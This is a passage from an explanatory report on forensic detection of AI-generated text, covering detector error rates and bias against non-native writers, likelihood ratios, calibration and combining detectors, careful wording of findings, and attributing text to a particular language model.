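The best-known evidence of unfair accusations comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), in which Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. According to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.22 percent of the TOEFL essays, and 97.8 percent were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors made few mistakes on the American essays.

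The proposed explanation was that people writing in a second language may use a narrower range of words, which makes their text more predictable, or lower in perplexity. Liang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, and the average share flagged rose from 5.19 to 56.65 percent. This result supports the explanation but does not prove it, because ChatGPT had rewritten the essays and some detectors may have flagged them for that reason.

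Later results conflict. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems flagged essays by learners of English more often than other essays, but Isley and colleagues found no such gap when they ran GPTZero on admissions essays. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The company was assessing its own product, but its result fits the evidence that detectors are unreliable on short texts.

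The explanation may not apply to every language either. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English result. Ozaman summarises the study as finding no systematic bias.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared documents by non-native writers before and after human editors corrected the English without changing the content. On documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 free detectors ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25.2 to 31.6 percent and lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7 to 7.6 percent. A human editor can make a text look more or less machine-written, depending on the detector.

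Park and colleagues applied the same cut-off to all 13 detectors after rescaling their scores, which probably explains some of the extreme rates. They tested no commercial products. They also had no comparison group of native writers, so their results show that style affects the verdict, but not that non-native writers fare worse than native ones.

Examiners should not quote the 2023 figures as the error rate of a current commercial detector, or assume that the bias has gone away. It seems to depend on the detector, the language and the length of the text. If the suspected author writes in a second language, the examiner should run the same version of the detector on texts of similar length that comparable writers produced before ChatGPT's release. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that a watermark test avoids this problem because its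 false positive rate does not depend on how the person writes.

### Is reliable detection possible in principle?

Some researchers expect detection to fail eventually, however good the software becomes. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves a limit that applies to any detector judging a single text. The limit depends on the *total variation distance* (TV) between machine and human writing. Any rule for flagging texts will flag some share of machine texts and some share of human texts, and TV is the largest difference between those shares that any possible rule can achieve. It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

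A detector is one of these rules, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts can catch no more than 11 percent of machine texts. Applying the same limit at every false positive rate from 0 to 1 and taking the area under the resulting curve gives:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing.

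The mathematics is sound, but it does not show that TV is small. That depends on how closely models, or the tools that rewrite their output, match human writing. The inequality also lets us calculate a minimum TV from a detector's results. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of machine texts with almost no false positives, so TV must have been about 0.97 or more for the texts in that test. Even for the rewritten government prose, Jev's AUC of 0.864 implies a TV of at least 0.48. The limit is therefore not what makes most detectors fail today, at least on texts of a few hundred words. It could become important for very short texts, or if rewriting tools improve.

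Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that small differences add up over many texts. Suppose TV is 0.1 and the best available test flags 55 percent of machine texts and 45 percent of human ones. The test is nearly useless on one text. But if an examiner has 100 texts from one source and calls the source a machine when the test flags more than half of them, the examiner will be wrong about 16 percent of the time. With 1,000 texts, the error rate falls below one in a thousand. The number of texts required grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving TV means collecting about four times as many. Janga and Zhan point out that this result applies to the number of whole texts, not the number of tokens within one text.

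The reply assumes that all the texts come from the same source, that they are independent of one another, and that the total variation distance (TV) between human and model text is above zero. Posts from a single bot network might come close to meeting these conditions, although posts written from one template would not be independent. A collection that mixes human-written and model-written texts would not meet them. The reply does not help the accounts clerk, who has only one email.

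## Turning a detector's score into a conclusion

Suppose the email to the accounts clerk came with a two-page letter from the supplier explaining the change of bank. The letter is long enough to test, and a detector returns "98% AI". Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that such a number may be, for example, a rescaled model score, a ranking against a reference collection, or the share of sentences that look machine-written. Most readers, though, would take it to mean a 98 percent chance that a machine wrote the letter.

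Scores from different detectors are not on the same scale. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces results from the RAID benchmark for several older detectors. With the cut-off at 0.95, Binoculars flagged no human texts, a classifier for ChatGPT's output flagged 10.4 percent of them, and LLMDet flagged 75.3 percent. LLMDet therefore gave most of the human texts a score of "95% AI" or higher.

A detector can also be confident and wrong. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's study, Pangram and GPTZero classified 19 web articles differently. Pangram's average confidence on those articles was 91 percent, and GPTZero's was 73 percent.

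### From a flag to a probability

True and false positive rates describe what a detector does when the author is known. An investigator has the opposite problem, knowing what the detector did and wanting to know the author. The *likelihood ratio* is the first step from one to the other. It is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival:

likelihood ratio = P(flag | machine) / P(flag | human)

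If the detector flags 90 percent of machine-written letters and 1 percent of human-written ones, the likelihood ratio for a flag is 90. This means a flag is 90 times as probable for a machine-written letter as for a human-written one.

The second step is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

If 1 percent of such letters are machine-written, the odds before the test are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 90 gives 90 to 99, or a probability of about 48 percent. If half of such letters are machine-written, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 90 to 1, which is about 99 percent. Counting 10,000 letters gives the same answers:

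| | 1% base rate | 50% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-written letters | 100 | 5,000 |
| Machine-written letters flagged | 90 | 4,500 |
| Human-written letters | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Human-written letters flagged | 99 | 50 |
| Chance that a flagged letter is machine-written | 90/189 ≈ 48% | 4,500/4,550 ≈ 99% |
| Chance that an unflagged letter is machine-written | 10/9,811 ≈ 0.1% | 500/5,450 ≈ 9% |

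The detector is the same in both columns.

Base rates vary a lot even within one medium. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5 percent of pages on .com sites contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with 5.8 percent on .gov sites. With a likelihood ratio of 90, the probability that a flagged page contains such text would be about 97 percent for a .com page and 85 percent for a .gov page. Nobody is likely to have a good base rate for letters from suppliers. The examiner can show the result for several base rates, or report only the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to whoever weighs all the evidence. Forensic scientists generally prefer to report the ratio. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, describe it as firmly established for DNA but still fairly new for text.

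The likelihood ratio also depends on the rival hypothesis. Suppose our detector flags 64 percent of letters that a person drafted and a model polished, about the share of polished abstracts that Pangram flagged in a study by Karr and colleagues. The ratio between "a model wrote the letter from a prompt" and "an employee wrote it and had a model polish it" is 90/64, or about 1.4, so the flag barely helps distinguish them. For office correspondence, where polishing is common, the choice of rival hypothesis matters more than small differences in accuracy between detectors.

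### How uncertain the error rate is

A measured false positive rate is an estimate from a limited number of texts. Allaham and Diakopoulos found no false positives in 200 human texts, but the true rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 200 independent texts is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 1.5 percent, so the test rules out only rates above about 1.5 percent at 95 percent confidence. For any test with no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of texts. Supporting the rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 that the vendors advertise would therefore take about 30,000 human texts without an error.

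Suppose the 1 percent false positive rate in our example came from two errors in 200 letters. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 3.6 percent, so the likelihood ratio could be as low as 25 or as high as about 740. With a 1 percent base rate, the probability that a machine wrote the flagged letter could then be anywhere from 20 to 88 percent, so the single figure of 48 percent suggests far too much precision.

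In October 2026, *The Atlantic* reported that the detector Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter" as AI-generated. The story had won Simbarashe Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing, and he denied using AI. The magazine defended its article by noting that Pangram had classified all 25 previous winners as human, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). But a detector that makes no errors on 25 human-written texts could still have a false positive rate of 11 percent.

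Better evidence that Pangram seldom flags human writing comes from Visokay and colleagues, who ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022 and found that it flagged two. Even allowing for chance, that suggests a rate below about 0.04 percent for web pages. The rate may not be as low for literary fiction by African writers, and 25 stories are too few to tell.

The Caine Prize organisers' review of how the author wrote the story included interviews and an analysis of the drafts' metadata (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). The drafts and timestamps indicated 27 hours of work, and the organisers let the award stand. Under Bayes' rule, such evidence has its own likelihood ratio, which can outweigh a detector's flag.

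### Calibrating the score

Treating every flag alike wastes information, because a score just above the threshold is weaker evidence than one far above it. *Calibration* turns each score into a likelihood ratio that matches observed outcomes. Barlow and colleagues explain the idea with weather forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain.

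The usual method is logistic regression. The examiner runs the detector on texts of known origin, gives the human and machine groups equal weight, and fits a line:

ln(likelihood ratio) = α + βx

where *x* is the score. Suppose the fit gives α = −4 and β = 8 for scores between 0 and 1. A score of 0.98 then has a likelihood ratio of e^3.84, or about 47, and a score of 0.6 has a ratio of only 2.2. A threshold of 0.5 would have flagged both.

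To check the calibration, the examiner needs a second set of texts of known origin. The standard measure is the *log-likelihood-ratio cost*, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over machine texts + average of log₂(1 + LR) over human texts]

A method that gives every text a ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1 and is useless. A perfect method approaches 0, and a badly misleading one can score above 1. Confident mistakes raise Cllr the most. Giving a human text a ratio of 90 adds log₂(91), or about 6.5, to the total for human texts, while giving a machine text the same ratio adds only 0.016 to the total for machine texts.

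In our example, a flag has a ratio of 90 and no flag has a ratio of 0.1/0.99, or about 0.10. If the error rates are right, Cllr is 0.28. If the detector actually flags 10 percent of letters by people like this supplier's staff, but the examiner keeps using the old ratios, Cllr rises to 0.57. Correcting the ratios to 9 and 0.11 lowers it to 0.47. It stays above 0.28 because the detector is worse at separating these letters, which calibration cannot fix. Barlow and colleagues note that there is no agreed value for a good Cllr, so it is most useful for comparing methods on the same texts.

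### Why the test texts must resemble the case

A large test can be worse than a small one if its texts are less like those the detector will be used on. Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of an open-weight Pangram model to flag 1 percent of human texts in a standard English collection. On real pages from before 2022, the model flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of pages in English and another language. If our detector's false positive rate rose by the same factors, its likelihood ratio would fall from 90 to 20 or about 3. With a 1 percent base rate, the chance that a flagged text was machine-written would fall from 48 percent to 17 or 3 percent.

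The false positives also clustered on particular websites, possibly because the detector reacted to page templates. Two hundred texts from five sources therefore provide much less evidence than 200 from different sources, and the confidence limits above would be too narrow for the five-source sample.

The forensic linguist Tim Grant, in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, argues that examiners should validate their protocol for the question in the case, not just validate a system in general. For the supplier's letter, that means testing the detector on comparable business letters written by people and by current models. Barlow and colleagues concede that nobody has defined how similar the test texts must be to those in the case, so the examiner has to choose and should explain the choice.

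An examiner with human comparison texts but few machine ones can use a simpler method called *conformal prediction*. It ranks the suspect text's score among the scores of *m* human texts:

p = (1 + number of human texts with an equal or higher score) / (m + 1)

If one of 199 human letters scores at least as high as the suspect letter, *p* is 2/200, or 1 percent. Flagging only texts with *p* at or below 1 percent keeps the expected false positive rate to at most 1 percent. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) explains that this guarantee requires the comparison texts to be *exchangeable* with the suspect text. This means that if a person wrote the suspect text, it could just as well have been one of the comparison texts.

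The guarantee is also an average over possible comparison sets. Janga and Zhan repeated the procedure on 300 random splits of their data, aiming for a rate of 5 percent. With Binoculars and 200-token texts, the actual rate was usually between 3.2 and 6.8 percent. *p* gives only one of the two parts of a likelihood ratio, because it doesn't account for how often machine texts get such a score.

### Combining two detectors

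If a second detector with the same error rates also flags the letter, multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the detectors' errors are independent, both on human texts and on machine texts. If they are, the combined ratio would be 90 × 90 = 8,100, which would turn a 1 percent base rate into a probability of 98.8 percent.

Suppose instead that the second detector flags half of the human letters that the first wrongly flagged, and 95 percent of the machine letters that the first caught. The second flag multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. The combined ratio is 171 and the probability is 63 percent.

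Detectors can share many of their errors. Schnell notes that in Liang and colleagues' 2023 test on TOEFL essays, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. If the detectors had erred independently at the same average false positive rate, they would have unanimously flagged at most three. The same predictable wording probably misled all seven, so their agreement was weak evidence of who wrote the essays.

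Detectors that work differently may produce independent false positives but still miss the same machine text. Visokay and colleagues compared the open Pangram model, a trained classifier, with Binoculars, a probability test. Of 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, 5,278 were flagged by both detectors, close to the 5,422 expected if their false positives were independent. But on machine text they tended to miss the same items, with a correlation of 0.27 on RAID. When both detectors flag a text, an examiner can reasonably multiply their likelihood ratios, at least for similar web pages, but when both label a text human, the evidence is weaker than the product suggests.

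Two detectors from the same company are a poor pair because they can miss the same texts. Pangram 4 missed 36 percent of the machine-generated texts that the open Pangram model missed, but only 4 percent of those the open model caught. The researchers left Pangram 4 out of their estimate because including it would have counted the same evidence twice.

Requiring very different detectors to agree can mean missing most AI-generated content. In a test on images, *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) found that requiring two detectors to agree, instead of accepting a flag from any one, cut false positives from 28 to 2 percent. The two most dissimilar detectors never flagged the same real image, but only 7.5 percent of the AI images were flagged by both.

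Statistical models can allow for errors that detectors share, but what they learn may not carry over to new material. *FIBER* treats texts like exam questions of varying difficulty, which allows for several detectors failing on the same hard text. Combining detectors this way raised the AUC from 0.600 to 0.664 on texts similar to its training data. On texts from other sources, Fast-DetectGPT alone scored 0.922, higher than the two combined versions (0.889 and 0.911).

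The safest approach is to treat a pair of detectors as a single test. The examiner measures how often both detectors flag the same text, among comparable human texts and among comparable machine texts, then divides the machine rate by the human rate. The same method gives a ratio for cases in which the detectors disagree.

### Screening a million messages and judging one document

If a platform used our detector to screen a million messages, 1 percent of them machine-written, it would get 9,000 correct flags and 9,900 false ones. If a stricter threshold caught only 60 percent of the machine-written messages but wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of the human ones, the platform would get 6,000 correct flags and 99 false ones, which its staff could realistically review.

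The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If a false alarm does harm *C* and a missed machine text does harm *M*, acting makes sense when the probability that a machine wrote the text is above C/(C + M). A platform that only sends the message for a second check might judge a false alarm a tenth as harmful as a miss. Its threshold is then 9 percent, and a probability of 48 percent is well above that. For a disciplinary panel that considers a false accusation 99 times as bad as a missed offence, the threshold is 99 percent. Even with a 50 percent base rate, the probability after a flag from our detector is just below that.

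Screening can also measure how common machine text is without deciding about any one message:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the first screen above, the detector flags 1.89 percent of messages, and the formula gives (1.89 − 1)/(90 − 1), or 1 percent. If the false positive rate were 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent, the answer would be 0.44 percent. When machine text is rare, a small error in the false positive rate can therefore change the estimate a lot. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page.

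Someone judging one person's work may still be screening without noticing it. Isley and colleagues found that false positive rates rose when they counted applicants instead of essays, since each applicant had submitted several. With a 1 percent false positive rate per essay and five essays per applicant, 4.9 percent of honest applicants would get at least one flag if the errors were independent.

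An investigator with one document can collect new evidence, which would be impractical for a million documents. Schnell recommends asking the writer to explain an example, defend a claim or extend the argument. This tests whether the writer understands the work, although nerves can affect the answers. In the clerk's case, calling the supplier would be quicker.

### Wording the finding

A report should name both hypotheses, describe the comparison texts, and give the ratio as a number. Words such as "strong" help a lay reader, but two examiners may use them for different ranges. A strong finding on the supplier's letter might read:

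> We compared two hypotheses: (A) a language model wrote this 850-word letter from a prompt, and (B) a person wrote it without a model. The detector flagged this letter. In our tests, it flagged 900 of 1,000 comparable letters written by models and 3 of 3,000 written by people. A flag is therefore about 900 times as probable under A as under B, or about 300 times if we read the test results cautiously. This is strong support for A over B. We did not test whether a person wrote the letter and a model then edited it.

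A weak finding needs the same details and a plainer warning:

> The detector flagged 60 percent of comparable letters written by models and 15 percent of those written by people. A flag is therefore about four times as probable if a model wrote the letter as if a person did. This is weak support for the view that a model wrote it, and other evidence could easily outweigh it.

For the clerk's short email, the result would be inconclusive:

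> The message has 45 words. In our tests at this length, the detector caught only about one in five machine-written messages, so we did not interpret its score. This is not a finding that a person wrote the message.

The examiner should decide what length of text is too short before seeing the score. Janga and Zhan's rule allows this because it depends only on how well the detector performs at each length. When they required a detector to be plausibly capable of catching 80 percent of machine texts, none of their three detectors qualified at any length up to 200 tokens. When they required 50 percent, only Binoculars qualified, and only at 200 tokens.

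The best-known reporting error is the *prosecutor's fallacy*, which confuses the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence. An example is the claim that, because the detector flags only 1 percent of human letters, there is a 99 percent chance that a machine wrote this one. If machines write 1 percent of letters, the chance is 48 percent. The opposite mistake is to dismiss the flag because the detector would also flag 10,000 of a million human letters, even though the flag multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the letter by 90.

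A report should also avoid the phrase "consistent with AI authorship", because the same result may be equally consistent with a human author. It should not say a detector has "no false positives" without giving the number of texts it was tested on. If one detector flagged the letter and two did not, the report should mention all three.

Schnell also warns against inferring from "this text resembles machine writing" that "a machine produced it", and then that "this person used AI" and "this person broke the rules". Each step needs further evidence. Even a likelihood ratio of 900 supports only the claim that a machine produced the text.

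## Identifying the model that produced the text

An investigator with strong evidence that a machine wrote the supplier's letter may next want to know which model it was. A watermark or a prompt leak can identify the model directly. Without either, the investigator has to compare the letter's style with that of known models, and Liu and colleagues point out that such conclusions are generally probabilistic.

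The main reason to identify the model is to find records of its use. If Claude wrote a letter, Anthropic may have the prompt and the account details, and a request to OpenAI would waste time. But the developer isn't always the right company to ask. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tested 165 models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hosting companies, and 53 companies hosted them. A developer may know only which reseller sent the prompt, in which case the investigator has to ask the reseller who the customer was.

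Model attribution can also link texts to one source. If 200 product reviews all seem to come from the same model, one operator may have produced them. This evidence is stronger when the model is less common. Suppose an operator uses only one model. If half of all machine-written reviews come from that model, a second review is only twice as likely to match the first if it comes from the same operator as if it comes from an unrelated one. If the model accounts for 1 percent of those reviews, a match is 100 times as likely.

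The model may also be weak evidence of the operator's resources. Someone who hosts their own open-weight model, as analysts believe the operators of Storm-1516 did with Llama 3, probably has some technical skill. But a good graphics card is enough to run a small model, and anyone can rent access to a large one.

### Closed and open sets of candidates

In a *closed-set* test, a classifier chooses from a fixed list of models that includes the true source. In an *open-set* test, the source may be missing from the list, so the classifier must be able to return "none of these". Most published accuracy figures come from closed-set tests. Casework is nearly always open-set, because hundreds of models are available and a person may have written the text.

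Attribution can also be *passive* or *active*. Passive attribution uses only text that already exists, such as the supplier's letter. In active attribution, investigators send chosen questions to a suspected service, such as a fraudulent customer-support chatbot, and study the answers. This is possible only while the service is running.

### Which features distinguish models

The best-known closed-set result comes from Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each, and tested it on 1,000 more from each. It named the right system 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They then removed different kinds of information and trained the classifier again:

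| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The full answer | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Most of the signal is therefore in word choice. Some of the words and phrases are conspicuous, such as ChatGPT's "certainly" and "overall" or Claude's "based on the text". Others are *function words*, grammatical words that readers rarely notice. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other systems.

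A simple classifier can use these differences by counting words and pairs of neighbouring words. It usually gives each count a weight called *TF-IDF*, which is high for a term that is frequent in this text but rare in the collection as a whole. Training then finds a set of multipliers for each candidate model, positive for terms that the model favours and negative for terms that it avoids. Adding up the multiplied counts gives each candidate *k* a score *sₖ*, and the classifier turns the scores into probabilities:

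P(k) = exp(sₖ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K)]

If the letter scores 2 for Claude, 1 for GPT and 0 for Gemini, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. They add up to 100 percent for any text, including one that a person or an unlisted model wrote, so a high probability for Claude means only that the other candidates fit worse.

Sun and colleagues got 85.5 percent accuracy from a simple classifier of this kind. Their best classifier instead used *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text's meaning and some of its style.

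Formatting can be almost as informative as wording. Żatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, trained a classifier on short sequences of characters from five commercial systems' answers to questions about gifts and brands. It was 97.8 percent accurate using only the first 800 characters of each answer. A second classifier that used only 24 measurements of formatting reached 95.8 percent. But pasting an answer into a plain email removes most of the headings, bullet points and bold text, so formatting is unlikely to help an examiner much with a letter or a social media post.

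### How much survives editing

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed study of these features. It used answers to 799 prompts from one model in each of eight families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT). All the answers to a given prompt went into either the training set or the test set, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising the prompt. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

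They sorted the features into four groups. *Behavioural* features include length, headings, lists, punctuation and repetition. *Stylometric* features include variety of vocabulary, function words and sequences of parts of speech. *Lexical* features are words, word pairs and sequences of three to five characters, and *semantic* features are embeddings. To remove surface cues, they cut up to 15 words from each end of an answer and stripped out formatting, capitals and punctuation. For the paraphrases, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite the whole answer. The accuracy in each case was:

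| Version of the text | Behavioural | Stylometric | Lexical | Semantic | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Surface cues removed | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| Paraphrased | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, then surface cues removed | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

An accuracy of 55.9 percent after so much damage is scientifically impressive, since it is more than four times what guessing would achieve. But the classifier still assigned 44 percent of the texts to the wrong family.

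The model is harder to identify from a short text. When only 50 words of a paraphrased and stripped answer were used, accuracy was about 22 percent for words from the beginning or middle and 27 percent for words from the end. The email to the accounts clerk is similarly short, with 45 words.

The task given to the model also strongly affects accuracy. When Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, it was 95.3 percent accurate on arguments and advice, 87.8 percent on creative writing and 84.7 percent on explanations. Accuracy was only 35.9 percent on passages that the models had rewritten and 39.4 percent on texts that combined supplied notes. Rewriting and combining notes leave a model fewer choices. A fraudster who has a model rework one of the supplier's genuine letters is giving it this kind of task.

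Subtracting the average embedding of all eight models' answers to a prompt from the embedding of each answer helped with the difficult tasks, because it removes what the prompt contributed. Accuracy on rewritten passages rose to 48.8 percent. An investigator normally cannot do this because the prompt is unknown, but one who has recovered it from a prompt leak could run it through each candidate model and try something similar.

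### Closely related models

Models from the same family are much harder to tell apart. For six pairs of Llama models, the combined classifier picked the right one 61 to 72 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. The hardest pair was the small and large versions of Llama 3.1. The classifier did better within the Claude and Mistral families, separating Claude Haiku 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4 with 82.9 percent accuracy and two releases of Mistral Small with 94.4 percent.

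Modarres and colleagues also tested *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The combined classifier separated a Llama teacher from its student with 74.6 percent accuracy, a Gemma pair with 77.9 percent and a Mistral pair with 99.6 percent. Light fine-tuning was harder to detect. After the researchers fine-tuned two small models on mathematics problems, classifiers distinguished the fine-tuned versions from the originals only about 60 percent of the time for Llama and 70 percent for Qwen, averaged over different strengths of fine-tuning.

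### Other languages

Attribution was about as accurate in Persian (86.4 percent) and Chinese (83.6 percent) as in English when the classifier was trained and tested on the same language. When it was trained on one of the three languages and tested on another, accuracy fell to between 20 and 39 percent.

Much longer texts can give better results. For *MultiGhostBench*, Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had five models write 928 books in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words each. They scored classifiers by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the individual models. A multilingual neural classifier trained on Italian books scored 0.98 on Spanish ones, but classifiers trained on other languages averaged only 0.58 on Chinese. Methods based on word sequences usually scored close to zero in a new language. For a letter or a post, the examiner should train and test in the language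 of the case.

### When the true model is not a candidate

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without any examples from Grok, then gave it Grok's answers, so the true source was not among its options. It labelled 82.8 percent of them as ChatGPT's. An investigator who saw such a consistent result across a batch of texts might well have taken it as confirmation that ChatGPT wrote them.

Classifiers usually handle texts from unlisted models with a confidence threshold, below which they answer "unknown". A high threshold rejects more of these texts but also discards correct answers about listed models. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu et al., 2026) tested this on books by ten models, leaving out one model at a time. Given plenty of training books, several methods had a macro-F1 of about 0.96 when the true model was on the list. When it was missing, the best method scored 0.58, and a classifier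 based on word sequences fell from 0.96 to 0.28.

TRACE, the method that scored 0.58, uses a small language model to measure how uncertain each next word is, then compares how that uncertainty changes from word to word. It also rejected books by human authors perfectly, whereas one of the neural classifiers scored only 0.16 on them. However, Shetty and colleagues consider adapting TRACE to texts of fewer than 10,000 tokens an open problem, so it is not yet suitable for a two-page letter.

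It is not yet clear which method works best on text from unlisted models. Greco and colleagues found that, with enough training data, classifiers based on word sequences worked best in five of the six languages they tested. They suggest that the neural classifier may become overconfident as it is trained on more text from the listed models.

If the suspected model has open weights, the examiner can test whether that particular model wrote the text. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) does this using the probabilities that the candidate models assign to each token. The examiner therefore has to be able to run the candidates, which rules out most commercial systems. In the paper's experiments, the alternatives were three other known models, so a positive result would not exclude a model outside that set.

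### New versions and changed settings

Classifiers are also less accurate on newer versions of the models. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the oldest of four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then tested them on the three later versions. Sun and colleagues' classifier was 99.6 percent accurate on the versions it was trained on and 72.0 percent accurate on the later ones. Its accuracy fell to 65.3 percent when the kind of writing changed too.

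Ko and colleagues built a more robust method called ATLAS. It takes one open-weight model and trains a small add-on for each model family. With the Claude add-on, for instance, the model becomes good at predicting Claude's text. To attribute a text, ATLAS computes the probability of each token with every add-on, then limits how much any one token can count.

The limit can keep one unusual token from outweighing the rest of a passage, as a simplified example with two candidates, A and B, shows. Suppose the passage has ten tokens. For nine of them, A's add-on gives twice the probability that B's does. For the tenth, an unusual product name, B's gives 2,000 times the probability that A's does. Multiplying the probabilities favours B, because 2,000 is more than 2⁹, or 512. If each candidate instead scores 1 for a token where it has the higher probability, and otherwise its own probability divided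 by its rival's, A wins with an average of 0.90 to B's 0.55.

ATLAS identified the model family with 84.3 percent accuracy on later versions and 74.3 percent when the kind of writing changed as well. This is clearly better, but in the second case ATLAS still chose the wrong family for about one text in four, even though the texts were unedited and the true family was always among the candidates.

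How a model is used can affect attribution as much as its version. In Ko and colleagues' tests, ATLAS was still 98.0 percent accurate when the only changes were a new subject area and an instruction to adopt a persona. Żatuchin found a much larger effect in one part of the collection, where the systems could search the web and some prompts asked for sources. A classifier trained on the other parts attributed none of Grok's 120 answers there to Grok. The version of Grok may also have differed, so web search and the prompts might not explain the whole failure.

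### Models trained on each other's output

Developers often train a model on text written by another model, and the new model can pick up the other's style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier could tell the two models' text apart 96.5 percent of the time before the fine-tuning, but only 59.8 percent of the time afterwards.

Ko and colleagues used this effect to look for teachers, the models whose output was used to train other models. With only GPT, Claude and Gemini as candidates, ATLAS identified the right teacher for all six models whose teachers were known, attributing between 63 and 94 percent of each model's texts to that teacher. The researchers then tested models whose developers have not reported any such teacher. ATLAS attributed most of the texts from three of these models to Claude: 93.8 percent for MiniMax-M2.7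 Turbo, 85.2 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and 84.7 percent for GLM 5.2. It attributed 90.6 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT. The resemblance doesn't prove that these developers used Claude's or GPT's output, and the researchers do not assume that they did.

These results are compatible with those on teacher and student models. A classifier trained on text from both can usually separate them, but one trained only on the teacher's text will tend to attribute the student's text to the teacher.

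This is a serious problem for an investigator who wants records. If a classifier labels 95 percent of Claude's letters as Claude's, and also 85 percent of Kimi's, the label is only about 1.1 times as probable when Claude wrote the letter as when Kimi did. The investigator might ask Anthropic for records that don't exist because the operator ran Kimi on rented hardware. Collecting more texts would not help, because 100 letters from Kimi would produce about 85 "Claude" labels. A simple check for unfamiliar models would not help either. ATLAS can reject a text if none of its add-ons predicts it better than the original model does, but this check rejected at most 0.4 percent of the texts from any of the seven recent models in the main test.

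The examiner's best protection is to include likely imitators, especially popular open-weight models, among the candidates and to report how often the classifier confuses them.

### Questioning a live service

Active attribution can work with very short answers. Bruckner asked each model to name a random number, colour, animal or city, or to answer a similar question, in four languages. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. Asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

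Bruckner repeated each question 15 or 30 times and compared how often each answer occurred. The model with the closest answer frequencies belonged to the same family as the tested model 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent by chance. The method was better at checking whether a service runs the model it claims to run. At the threshold where it rejected true claims as often as it accepted false ones, both error rates were 7.3 percent. Carefully designed questions can make identification more accurate. According to Żatuchin, the tool LLMmap distinguished 42 model versions from eight exchanges with more than 95 percent accuracy.

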